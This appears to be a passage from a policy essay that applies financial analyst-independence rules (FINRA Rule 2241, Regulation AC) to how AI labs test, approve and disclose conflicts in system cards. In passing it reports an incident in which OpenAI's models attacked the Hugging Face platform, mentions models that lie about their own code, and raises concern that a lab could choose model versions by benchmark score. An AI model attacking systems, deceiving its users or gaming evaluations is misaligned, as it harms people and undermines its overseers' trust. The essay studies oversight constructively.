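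Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision and defended chaperoning in particular. Cook replied that firms can still use chaperones where they make sense. He also pointed out that analysts from several of the settling banks had broken FINRA's rules by helping to solicit business for a proposed IPO in 2014, while the settlement was in force.

Cook's example shows that chaperoning can fail, but not how many improper conversations the requirement prevented. A banker would probably have found it harder to demand a better rating for GoTo with a lawyer listening, but chaperones can't supervise conversations they don't know about.

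### How OpenAI tests and approves a model

OpenAI is the easiest lab to compare with a bank, because it has published parts of its approval process and reporters have followed its reorganisations closely. Other labs may work differently.

The people who test OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities belong to its safety organisation, which has been reorganised twice this year. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him.

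In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Whether or not the team still exists, different people are now responsible for different risks.

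A tester's findings therefore seem to go to a subject leader, then Jain, then Glaese. Research at a lab mostly means building models, so putting safety under a research executive isn't as bad as putting a bank's research analysts under the head of banking. But the Global Settlement allowed the heads of research and banking to share a boss only if that boss had no direct responsibility for banking. Someone whose title covers both research and safety would probably fail an equivalent test.

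Testers also depend on whoever sets the launch date. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). GPT-4o was a new flagship model, not a minor update for which nine days might be enough. A bank's analyst who needs another week can usually publish a week later, but a lab's testers may have to ask the company to postpone a product.

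Several groups at OpenAI can affect whether a model is released. According to the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

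A board committee outranks everyone with a sales target, but it meets only occasionally and relies on what staff tell it, so its power to delay a launch depends on the quality of their reports. Launches can be delayed in practice. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the "Critical" threshold. According to The Next Web, the company hasn't said who made that decision, so the slowdown isn't evidence for any particular one of these bodies.

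Approving a model's safeguards is also different from approving their public description in a system card. SB 53 doesn't limit who inside a lab may edit a card, so a head of sales could lawfully rewrite the summary if the result wasn't misleading. Labs can also edit outsiders' contributions, as Anthropic could with METR's summary for Mythos 5.2.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The most detailed allegations of commercial pressure on a lab's publications concern OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025, and at least one other member of the team left in the same period. His farewell message described a conflict between doing serious research and working as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised a WIRED investigation.

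Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and that it preferred positive results. The team had recently reported, for instance, that AI saved the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the team's work had expanded since the company hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and covered possible disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI should still discuss "hard subjects". But he argued that the company should take responsibility for the outcomes because it also puts AI into the world.

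Kwon is right that a company should do more than publish a paper when it finds that its product is putting people out of work. But his argument also gives a manager a respectable reason to hold a paper back until the company has a solution, which could take years. Rule 2241 is meant to prevent this kind of reasoning in banks by requiring them to promote research that reflects analysts' "truly held opinions".

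The evidence of suppression is fairly weak. It consists mainly of departing employees' views and anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names a paper that OpenAI blocked. The reporting line is more troubling. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is best known for managing political crises. Even if Lehane never edited a draft, economists would know that their boss's boss had to defend the company in public. A bank that put its analysts under an investment banker would break provision (C) even if no one could prove the banker had changed a report.

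### What a lab could copy

The ban on reviewing drafts would be fairly easy to transfer. Sales and marketing staff don't need to read a system card before it is final, because they can quote the final version in the launch announcement. The lab would have to finish the card a few days before launch, but that would be an improvement anyway.

Engineers need to check facts, such as which version of a model was tested, and FINRA's fact-checking procedure would suit this well. The testers would first give compliance staff a full draft, including their judgement on whether the model had crossed a threshold. Engineers would then see only the descriptive sections. If the testers later changed their judgement, they would have to explain why in writing. An engineer who found a mistake could still get it corrected, and a change made to help the launch would at least be on record.

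AI labs could also adopt the rule on budget control, but safety testers need more than money. They need time with the finished model and computing power that the lab could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. A lab that copied provision (D) word for word could fund its safety team generously and still give it only nine days for testing. The managers who set the budget should therefore also set a minimum testing period, and none of them should be responsible for the launch.

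A lab's head of safety could report to the chief executive or a board committee. Provision (C) concerns who controls an analyst, so a lab could follow it while testers sit beside the engineers every day, as long as their boss is in the safety team. Working side by side would help address the concern that testers might lose touch with the models. The Next Web made a version of this argument for OpenAI's reorganisation, saying that a central risk team can become a place where staff file warnings and nobody acts on them, while the people who know the models best write none of the assessments.

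Provision (B), on coverage, needs more adaptation. A bank can choose not to write about a company, but SB 53 already requires large developers to report on every new frontier model. A lab still chooses which risks to study and which tests to run.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for signs of commercial influence on such choices in 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes topics in real-world use, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical advice. Strauss and colleagues linked this neglect to business incentives. But only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these topics, so sales pressure can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues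 point out that university researchers also have little access to data on how people use the models.

Safety staff should still have the final say over a lab's tests. The rule on dropping coverage of a company could also be useful for labs. If a lab stopped running a test it had reported for earlier models, it would have to publish a last result and explain why it stopped. Labs often have good reasons to retire a test, such as every new model getting full marks, and readers would then know when that was the reason.

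The bans on pitches and road shows would transfer easily but achieve less. A lab could keep its testers out of sales meetings and forbid its sales staff to promise customers a reassuring card. But customers sometimes have good technical questions about safety that perhaps only a tester can answer properly. One possible compromise, based on the rule on three-way meetings, is to let testers speak to customers without sales staff present.

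Quiet periods stop a bank from praising shares it has just helped to sell, but they would be harmful if labs copied them literally. A lab's customers need the system card before they start using the model, so a ten-day silence after launch would be a milder version of what Google and xAI did in 2025. It would make more sense to require labs to publish the card a few days before releasing the model, so that outsiders could read a 300-page document first.

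### Why a full barrier would not work

A complete barrier between testers and builders would make the tests worse. Testers need engineers to give them early versions of a model, explain its training and remove safeguards for some experiments. They also need to report problems while there is time to fix them. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain dangerous requests, and OpenAI replaced that variant before launch. Under a strict barrier, the builders would have learned of the fault only from the published card.

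Bank analysts don't face this problem, because they aren't supposed to improve the companies they cover. An analyst who thinks a company is badly run can just give its shares a "sell" rating. But at a lab, the most valuable result of a test may be a change to the model.

A narrower barrier could keep out sales staff and those responsible for the launch date but let engineers in. Testers would still face some pressure, since engineers want their model to succeed and may own shares in the lab. Labs could limit this pressure with rules modeled on the settlement's. Testers and engineers could discuss bugs freely, but would need a chaperone to discuss whether the model had crossed a threshold or how the card should describe a result. When a committee met to approve a release, the testers would have a chance to speak to it without the product's managers in the room.

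Labs already have strict information barriers of another kind, which keep secrets in and can make it risky for a tester to speak to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR's audit of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI didn't link the firings to METR. It said an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

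The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But a lab that wants its testers to be candid should write down in advance what they may tell an outside evaluator, so they don't have to guess.

### Legal review and a log of edits

Even a bank with good barriers between analysts and bankers lets its lawyers read every draft report. It more or less has to, because an inaccurate report can break the law. But a banker who can't ask an analyst to soften a report might get around the barriers by mentioning concerns to a lawyer, who could then raise them as legal risks.

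FINRA's rule offers only limited protection. It does not count legal and compliance reviewers as people with influence over a report's content, as long as they have no authority to dictate a particular recommendation, rating or price target. That leaves them a lot of room to change everything else. The settlement required research to have its own legal and compliance staff, which helped a little because those lawyers did not also work for the bankers.

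The loophole would be wider at a lab because a system card has no single "buy" or "sell" rating, and much of its meaning is in phrases such as "low risk" or "some uncertainty". A lawyer could change a reader's impression without changing any test score. Such edits could make the card more or less reassuring. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives lawyers a reason to cut boasts that the lab can't support, but they also have a reason to cut frank admissions, which someone suing the lab could quote in court.

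A log of edits would make this easier to check. It would record each substantive change from the first complete draft onward, who requested it, why, and whether the testers agreed. FINRA already requires something similar when a rating changes after a fact check, and OpenAI keeps a public log of changes made to its cards after publication. A log of changes made before publication would contain security details and trade secrets, so it would be better to show it to the board's safety committee, a regulator or an outside evaluator than to publish it. Six AI companies have promised to have internal safety teams under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, and those teams could keep the logs.

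Keeping the log would take little effort, since any word processor can track changes. People would still find ways around it. A manager could make a request in person, and a tester who expected an argument could leave the awkward paragraph out of the first draft. The log also would not record papers that researchers decided not to write. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him, according to Gizmodo.

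Henry Blodget would also have had little trouble with one, since nobody needed to edit his report on GoTo.

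## Pay, shareholdings and personal certification

Information barriers are of little use when an analyst already wants what the bankers want. Henry Blodget, who gave Merrill Lynch's managers a long list of his banking deals, had reason to share the bankers' aims. American regulators therefore also wrote rules for individual analysts, covering what their bonuses can depend on, which shares they can trade and what they must sign.

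### Pay and personal trading under Rule 2241

Under provision (E) of FINRA's Rule 2241, a bank can't base an analyst's pay on particular banking deals or on the analyst's contributions to the banking business. A bank couldn't lawfully use Blodget's list to set a bonus today. The end of the Global Settlement didn't change this, as Cook points out, and even firms that do very little banking have to follow key rules on pay. But a bank can still pay analysts partly out of revenues that include banking fees, as long as it discloses this in the research report.

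Provision (F) also requires a committee to approve, every year, the pay of each analyst who is primarily responsible for a report. The committee reports to the bank's board and has no members from investment banking. It considers the quality of the analyst's research, how well the recommendations matched the shares' later performance, and ratings from clients, colleagues and the sales force. It must also record its reasons, which makes it harder to reward an analyst quietly for a banking deal, because the bonus has to be justified in writing on other grounds.

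Provision (H) bans all of a bank's employees, not just bankers, from retaliating or threatening to retaliate against an analyst whose unfavourable report may hurt the bank's business. The bank can still fire an analyst for other reasons, so a dispute would probably depend on the bank's motive.

Provision (J) limits trading by analysts and members of their households:

- They can't profit from knowing what a report will say, or when it will appear, before its readers have had a chance to act on it.
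- They can't trade against the analyst's latest published recommendation, except in cases of financial hardship that the bank has defined in advance.
- They can't buy or receive shares before an IPO if the company is in the same type of business as those the analyst covers.

The last of these targets the kind of pre-IPO investments that the SEC's inspectors found in 2001. But none of the three stops analysts from owning shares in a company they cover. FINRA leaves that to disclosure and each bank's own policy.

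### What an analyst has to sign

Since April 2003, Regulation Analyst Certification has required every report to include a statement by the analyst that all the views in it "accurately reflect the research analyst's personal views" (wording from the legal reference site FindLaw). The analyst must also state that no part of their pay was, is or will be directly or indirectly related to those views. If any part was, the analyst must give the source, amount and purpose of the payment and warn that it may have influenced the recommendation. A bank that distributes a report without these statements breaks the rule.

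The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003) settles several practical questions that a lab would also face. The analysts primarily responsible for a report must sign it, but their junior colleagues don't have to, and a bank can't avoid the requirement by taking everyone's name off the report. Supervisors can ask for changes, but if the analyst no longer agrees with the report after those changes, the analyst can't sign it and the bank can't send it out. The signature covers both the rating and the analysis, so a "buy" rating attached to a negative analysis could make the certification false.

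The signature costs very little. SEC staff estimated that signing would take one minute per report and cost about $2.8 million a year for the roughly 1.4 million reports that American brokers then published. The SEC also said the rule created no new liability, because an analyst who recommended shares without believing in them could already be guilty of fraud. The rule added a clear personal statement that a prosecutor could compare with the analyst's e-mails.

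In at least one case, the SEC suspended an analyst for a year and fined him $100,000 for keeping a "buy" rating on a company that he privately thought deserved a downgrade, according to Lofchie, in *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation*. He had wanted to stay on good terms with the company's managers, a motive that a ban on banking bonuses would not have addressed. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to the trade publication Compliance Week, which said the rule had been "extremely quiet" for its first 13 years. That may reflect greater honesty among analysts or more care about what they put in e-mails.

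### What lab employees own

Labs pay many of their staff partly in shares or share options. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the IPO price of $83, employees' options and stock units covered shares worth about $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million across roughly 5,300 workers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average overstates what a typical employee owns, because it doesn't subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options and because early employees probably hold much more than recent ones. It also covers all staff, not just those who work on safety.

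According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Trading began ten days after the company published its system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A bank's compliance department would have wanted to know which of the card's authors planned to sell, although the timing is not evidence that anyone slanted the card.

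OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly yet, although it filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Its employees can sell shares in occasional organised sales. These came to $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the sale reported in August 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. OpenAI bought the shares in the latest sale at a company valuation of $852 billion.

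Employee shareholdings create a bigger conflict of interest at an AI lab than at a bank. A bank's analyst may own shares in the bank, but one harsh report on a company like GoTo would hardly affect the bank's share price. A system card's author owns shares in the company that sells the product under review, and a bad result for an important model could directly lower their value.

#### A worked example

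Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test lead earns $400,000 a year and holds $2 million in the lab's shares, or five years' salary. Late in testing, the lead finds signs that the new model has crossed a danger threshold. If the lead reports this, the lab will delay the release and its share price will fall by 8%. If the lead plays the result down, the model will go on sale on time, but the share price will fall by 30% if the problem later becomes public.

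| | Change in share price | Change in the lead's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reports the result, release delayed | −8% | −$160,000 |
| Lead plays it down, problem stays hidden | None | None |
| Lead plays it down, problem becomes public | −30% | −$600,000 |

The lead gains financially from candour only if the chance of the problem becoming public is above about 27% ($160,000 divided by $600,000). Being able to sell half the shares just after the launch would weaken this incentive, because a later scandal would then cost the lead only $300,000 and the chance would have to be above 53%.

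The real effect could be much smaller, since a short delay might not move the share price, or the price might soon recover. It could also be larger, since 8% of Anthropic's gross average of $43.9 million is about $3.5 million. Most testers would presumably report a clear danger whatever it cost them. An ambiguous result is harder, because the lead could honestly defend either conclusion and would be $160,000 better off with one of them.

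### Exit agreements and whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused, meaning the stake they had already earned. An employee who wanted to speak publicly about a safety problem might therefore have lost several years' pay. After these terms became public, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

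California's SB 53 now bars labs from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, according to the text on FindLaw. It also bars labs from retaliating against covered employees who make such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most test leads. Other employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53, but not when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Early drafts also protected contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

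The law also requires larger developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give whistleblowers monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report (Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). From 2027, the attorney general must also publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

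In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers current and former employees, contractors and shareholders. If someone who made a report is later fired or demoted, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

These laws mostly protect people who report a grave danger or a breach of the law. FINRA's ban on retaliation, by contrast, protects an analyst who simply writes something bad for business. Customers should know if a model often lies about its own code, but a tester who reports this is probably not reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

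SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The section on covered employees lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate the problem. Outside evaluators aren't on the list, so the law might not have protected Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

### Signatures and a ban on retaliation

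A lab could copy the ban on retaliation almost word for word. The ban should cover any finding in a system card, however minor, and anything testers tell an outside evaluator within agreed limits. A committee that reviews testers' pay each year and excludes sales and product managers would help enforce the ban, because its records would show whether a tester's bonus fell after a bad result and the committee's stated reason.

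The committee would struggle to reward accuracy, though. A bank can compare a "buy" rating with the share price a year later, but catastrophes are so rare that a tester who called every model safe would nearly always appear to be right. It would be better for testers to predict outcomes that others will soon check, such as whether outside experts will get past a model's safeguards within three months of release.

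Certification would also take little effort. No single person can vouch for a 300-page card, so the leads for biology, cybersecurity and alignment would each sign their own section and the sentences about it in the summary. Each would certify that the text gives their own view of whether the model crossed a threshold, and that their pay didn't depend on the answer. A lead who owns many shares might hesitate to certify the second statement, and the certificate should mention the shares regardless.

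The main benefit is that a test lead could refuse to sign. The lab could respond by finding someone more agreeable, so the card should say if the original lead declined. The SEC has a similar rule for analysts. If an analyst doesn't certify the views they expressed in a public appearance, the bank must say so in that analyst's reports for the next 120 days.

Personal certification would be a weaker safeguard at a lab than at a bank, because the SEC can suspend an analyst from the industry, while a tester has no licence to lose. It also doesn't guard against people who have convinced themselves of a convenient opinion, which is easier to do when they own $2 million of the lab's shares.

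### Reducing the stake of the people who sign off

FINRA's ban on receiving shares before an IPO would apply to nearly everyone who worked at Anthropic before November 2026. If it covered all testers, it would also make them hard to hire. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between September 2025 and February 2026, from $183 billion to $380 billion, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). A tester paid only in cash would have missed that gain while colleagues grew rich. Even current shareholders can be reluctant to sell. In Anthropic's staff sale early in 2026, employees sold less than the $5–6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some were waiting for the IPO, as 金融界 noted.

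Some partial remedies would be easier to adopt. The table applies them to the invented test lead.

| Remedy | What would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the shares | Readers would know about the $2 million | The lead would still lose $160,000 from a delay |
| Preset sale schedule | The lead couldn't time sales around a report | The lead would still want a high price on each sale date |
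| Longer holding period | A later scandal would cost the lead more | A delay would still cost $160,000 |
| Cash instead of new shares | The stake would stop growing | The lead would keep the existing shares |
| Sign-off by someone without shares | The person deciding would lose nothing from a delay | That person would still rely on the lead's evidence |

Anthropic was considering making all employees use trading plans that fix the timing, amount and price of share sales in advance, according to AskFuzz's *Anthropic May Mandate Employee Stock Sale Plans Post IPO*, a summary of reporting by The Information. Companies usually use such plans only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. The plans would deal well with the first of FINRA's trading limits, on profiting from advance knowledge of a report, but they wouldn't reduce what a delay costs the people who recommend it.

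Anthropic also accepts in principle that some of its overseers shouldn't own shares. Its IPO filing, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. But the trustees don't sign system cards, and the founders and employees together can overrule them, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Most of those founders and employees presumably own shares.

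Applying strict rules to very few people is probably the most practical option. A lab with thousands of employees might need only a dozen to give final approval to its safety findings. It could pay them well in cash and have them sell their existing shares on a preset schedule before they take the job. Without shares, they would have one less reason to fear a later scandal, but the pay committee could defer part of their cash for a few years and cancel it if they turned out to have hidden a problem. More junior test leads could keep their shares, disclose them and sign for their own sections.

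Even someone with no shares would feel some pressure. A decision to delay a major release could cost thousands of colleagues money, and the person who made it would still have to work with them.

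## Disclosing conflicts of interest in the report

Barriers and pay rules can't remove every conflict of interest. A bank can keep its analysts away from its bankers and still earn millions from a company those analysts rate. Rule 2241 therefore requires the bank to tell readers about the conflicts that remain, and to publish some figures that help them judge whether it rates its clients too favorably.

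### What a stock report must disclose

Paragraph (c)(4) of the rule, in FINRA's text, sets out what a bank must disclose at the time it publishes a report.

| Whose interest | What the bank must disclose |
|---|---|
| The analyst's | Any stake in the company's shares or debt, including options and bets on a fall, held by the analyst or the analyst's household |
| | Pay based partly on the bank's investment banking revenues |
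| | Any payment from the company in the past 12 months |
| The bank's | Ownership of 1% or more of any class of the company's common shares |
| | Any public sale of the company's securities that the bank managed in the past 12 months |
| | Banking fees from the company in the past 12 months, and any the bank expects or intends to seek in the next three |
| | Payment for anything else in the past 12 months, and the type of services if the company was a client |
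| | Whether the bank makes a market in the shares (stands ready to buy and sell them) |
| Either's | Any other material conflict that the analyst, or anyone able to influence the report, knows or has reason to know about |

An analyst must disclose even a single share, but the bank must disclose its own holdings only when they reach 1% of the company. A threshold for banks seems reasonable, since a large bank probably owns a little of almost everything. But 1% of a company worth $50 billion is $500 million, so a bank could own almost that much without reaching the threshold. It would still have to decide whether the stake was a material conflict.

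The item on future fees covers business the bank hasn't won yet, which is where it has the most reason to write favorably about a company. However, a bank can leave out a disclosure that would reveal confidential information about a specific future deal, such as an unannounced merger, so readers may not be told about a conflict when it is strongest.

### Judging a bank by its past ratings

A list of conflicts shows why a bank might be biased, but not whether it is. Other parts of paragraph (c) cover how the bank rates companies overall. Each report must define every rating the bank uses, including its time horizon, and the definition must match the word's plain meaning. The bank must also publish the percentage of all its ratings that amount to "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage of companies in each group that were banking clients in the past 12 months.

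Suppose a bank rates 1,000 companies, of which 50% are buys, 40% holds and 10% sells. Its banking clients make up 30% of the buys, 20% of the holds and 5% of the sells. A reader with a calculator can work out the rest:

| | Banking clients (235) | Other companies (765) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 64% | 46% |
| Hold | 34% | 42% |
| Sell | 2% | 12% |

The bank is clearly kinder to its clients, though it might simply turn down business from companies its analysts dislike.

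Once a bank has had a rating or price target on a share for at least a year, its reports on that share must also include a chart of the daily closing price, going back up to three years. The chart marks each rating or price target and its date, so readers can see whether the analyst said "buy" just before the price collapsed.

These rules would have only partly helped readers of Merrill Lynch's January 2001 report on GoTo. Merrill would have had to disclose that it wanted more banking business from the company. But the percentages cover a whole bank, so they wouldn't have shown that Henry Blodget never gave an internet share either of the two lowest ratings. The report also would have had no chart, because Merrill had only just started covering GoTo.

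### Where the disclosures appear and who gets the report first

The disclosures must be "clear, comprehensive and prominent". A bank can print them on the front page or give the page number there, and an electronic report can link to them. A bank could therefore comply with one line at the front and several pages of small print at the back. A report on six or more companies can just direct readers to the disclosures. Analysts who discuss a share on television or at a conference must disclose many of the same conflicts aloud.

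When a bank stops covering a company, paragraph (f) requires it to send customers a final report through the usual channels, comparable in scope and detail to its earlier reports. If the bank can't practicably produce one, it must tell customers why it is ending coverage.

Under paragraph (g), a bank can't give its own traders or favoured customers a report before other customers entitled to it, even if the favoured customers pay for early access. It can sell separate research to long-term investors and short-term traders, even with conflicting ratings, if it warns customers that the two kinds of research may differ.

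A lab could do something similar by showing a system card to selected investors before publication. This matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company, because an investor who saw a worrying result a day early could sell first. But labs shouldn't copy paragraph (g) word for word, because a lab that finds its model can break into widely used software should tell the software's makers before it tells everyone else.

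### What AI evaluation reports leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed a partial equivalent of FINRA's list in *Audit Cards* (April 2025). An audit card gives the background to an AI evaluation, either separately or as part of a system card. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the process protected their integrity, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

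The integrity section is closest to Rule 2241. It covers how the lab chose the evaluator, who paid, what the contract and any confidentiality agreement allowed, and whether the lab might have shopped around for a favourable opinion.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for explaining how, but only 0.35 for access and resources. The average for integrity was 0.15, because three reports scored 1 and the other 17 scored 0. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators.

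All seven reports in the sample from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, scored zero for integrity, no better than the labs' reports. A zero doesn't mean an evaluator had something to hide. An evaluator that takes no money from labs has good reason to say so, as METR did in its 2026 note on Mythos 5.2. One expert interviewed for the paper blamed gaps in reporting on lack of time and a belief that technical details were enough.

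The scores are crude. They measure how much a report disclosed, not how good the tests were, and they predate California's SB 53. But few rules or policies of the time called for more disclosure. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and labs' own policies, only eight called for reports to cover integrity and two for access and resources.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

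In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A new version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions hadn't mentioned that support, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In the post, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the connection to OpenAI.

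Epoch AI confirmed most of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. According to Epoch, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch hadn't done so consistently.

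Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some commenters objected that OpenAI could still use the problems to compare versions of a model during development and keep whichever scored best.

*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who used those words to describe the presentation of o3. OpenAI had not yet answered Fortune's question about whether it had used its access in training o3. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine and saw no reason for OpenAI to lie about it, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on unseen problems.

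None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but people who saw the o3 result would have wanted to know that OpenAI owned FrontierMath and had most of the answers. FrontierMath tests ability, not safety, but a lab could fund a safety benchmark on the same terms.

A bank in Epoch's position would have had to disclose both the payment and the client relationship, even if it had signed a confidentiality clause. The only exception is for future banking deals. Epoch had no such rule to cite when it negotiated with a much richer customer. It has since promised to publish its sponsorship and data access agreements from the start.

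### A conflict statement for a system card

A lab could put the equivalent disclosures on one page at the front of a system card. The example below is for Heron 3, an invented model from an invented lab called Northmere.

| Field | Northmere's entry | Closest finance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and approval | Eleven safety staff wrote the card. The head of safety approved it. Sales staff saw only the final text. | Ban on review by bankers |
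| Shares | Nine authors own shares or options, four of them worth over $1 million. The head of safety owns none. | Analyst's holdings |
| Pay | Company revenue determines 20% of the authors' bonuses. | Pay based on banking revenues |
| Money at stake | Northmere expects Heron 3 to bring in over half of next year's revenue. | Fees sought in the next three months |
| Outside evaluators | Evaluator A: paid $400,000, about 8% of its yearly revenue; also advises Northmere on security. Evaluator B: unpaid, but received free use of Northmere's models. | Fees and client relations in the past 12 months |
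| Evaluators' terms | Each had 12 working days and could publish after launch. Northmere asked A for three changes and A made two. | Any other material conflict |
| Evaluators not used | One refused Northmere's confidentiality terms. | None |
| Benchmarks | Northmere paid for two of 31 and had seen the answers to one. | Any other material conflict |
| Changed or dropped tests | Northmere rewrote its biology threshold in May and dropped one coding test on which every model got full marks. | Rating definitions; notice when coverage ends |

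The last part of the page gives Northmere's record on its three earlier models. "Below" means Northmere judged the model to be below a danger threshold at launch, and "reached" means the model had crossed it.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | Below | Below | Below | None |
| Heron 2 | Below | Below | Below | Cybersecurity changed to "reached" after seven weeks, when an outside tester broke into a practice network |
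| Heron 2.5 | Below | Reached | Below | Biology changed to "reached" after five months, when Northmere repeated a test with better prompts |

Northmere made eight "below" judgements and later reversed two of them. Two mistakes are too few to prove bias, but a customer might reasonably be somewhat cautious about the next "below" judgement.

This record is less reliable than a chart of share prices, because a wrong judgement about a model may never come to light. A lab may have no corrections because its testers are excellent or because nobody has looked for errors. The page should therefore link to any tests outsiders have run since each launch.

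Most entries would take little work, because the lab already has the information. If Northmere objects to revealing its revenue forecast, it could give a broad range instead. It could also report shareholdings in bands without naming junior staff. The lab must publish the statement with the card, and must publish the card by launch. Some cards in 2025 came out after launch.

### Do warnings help readers?

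Disclosure helps only if readers respond sensibly to it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins up close and suggested a value for each. An estimator then read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

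One group of advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while the other two earned more when it was too high. In one of those two groups, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

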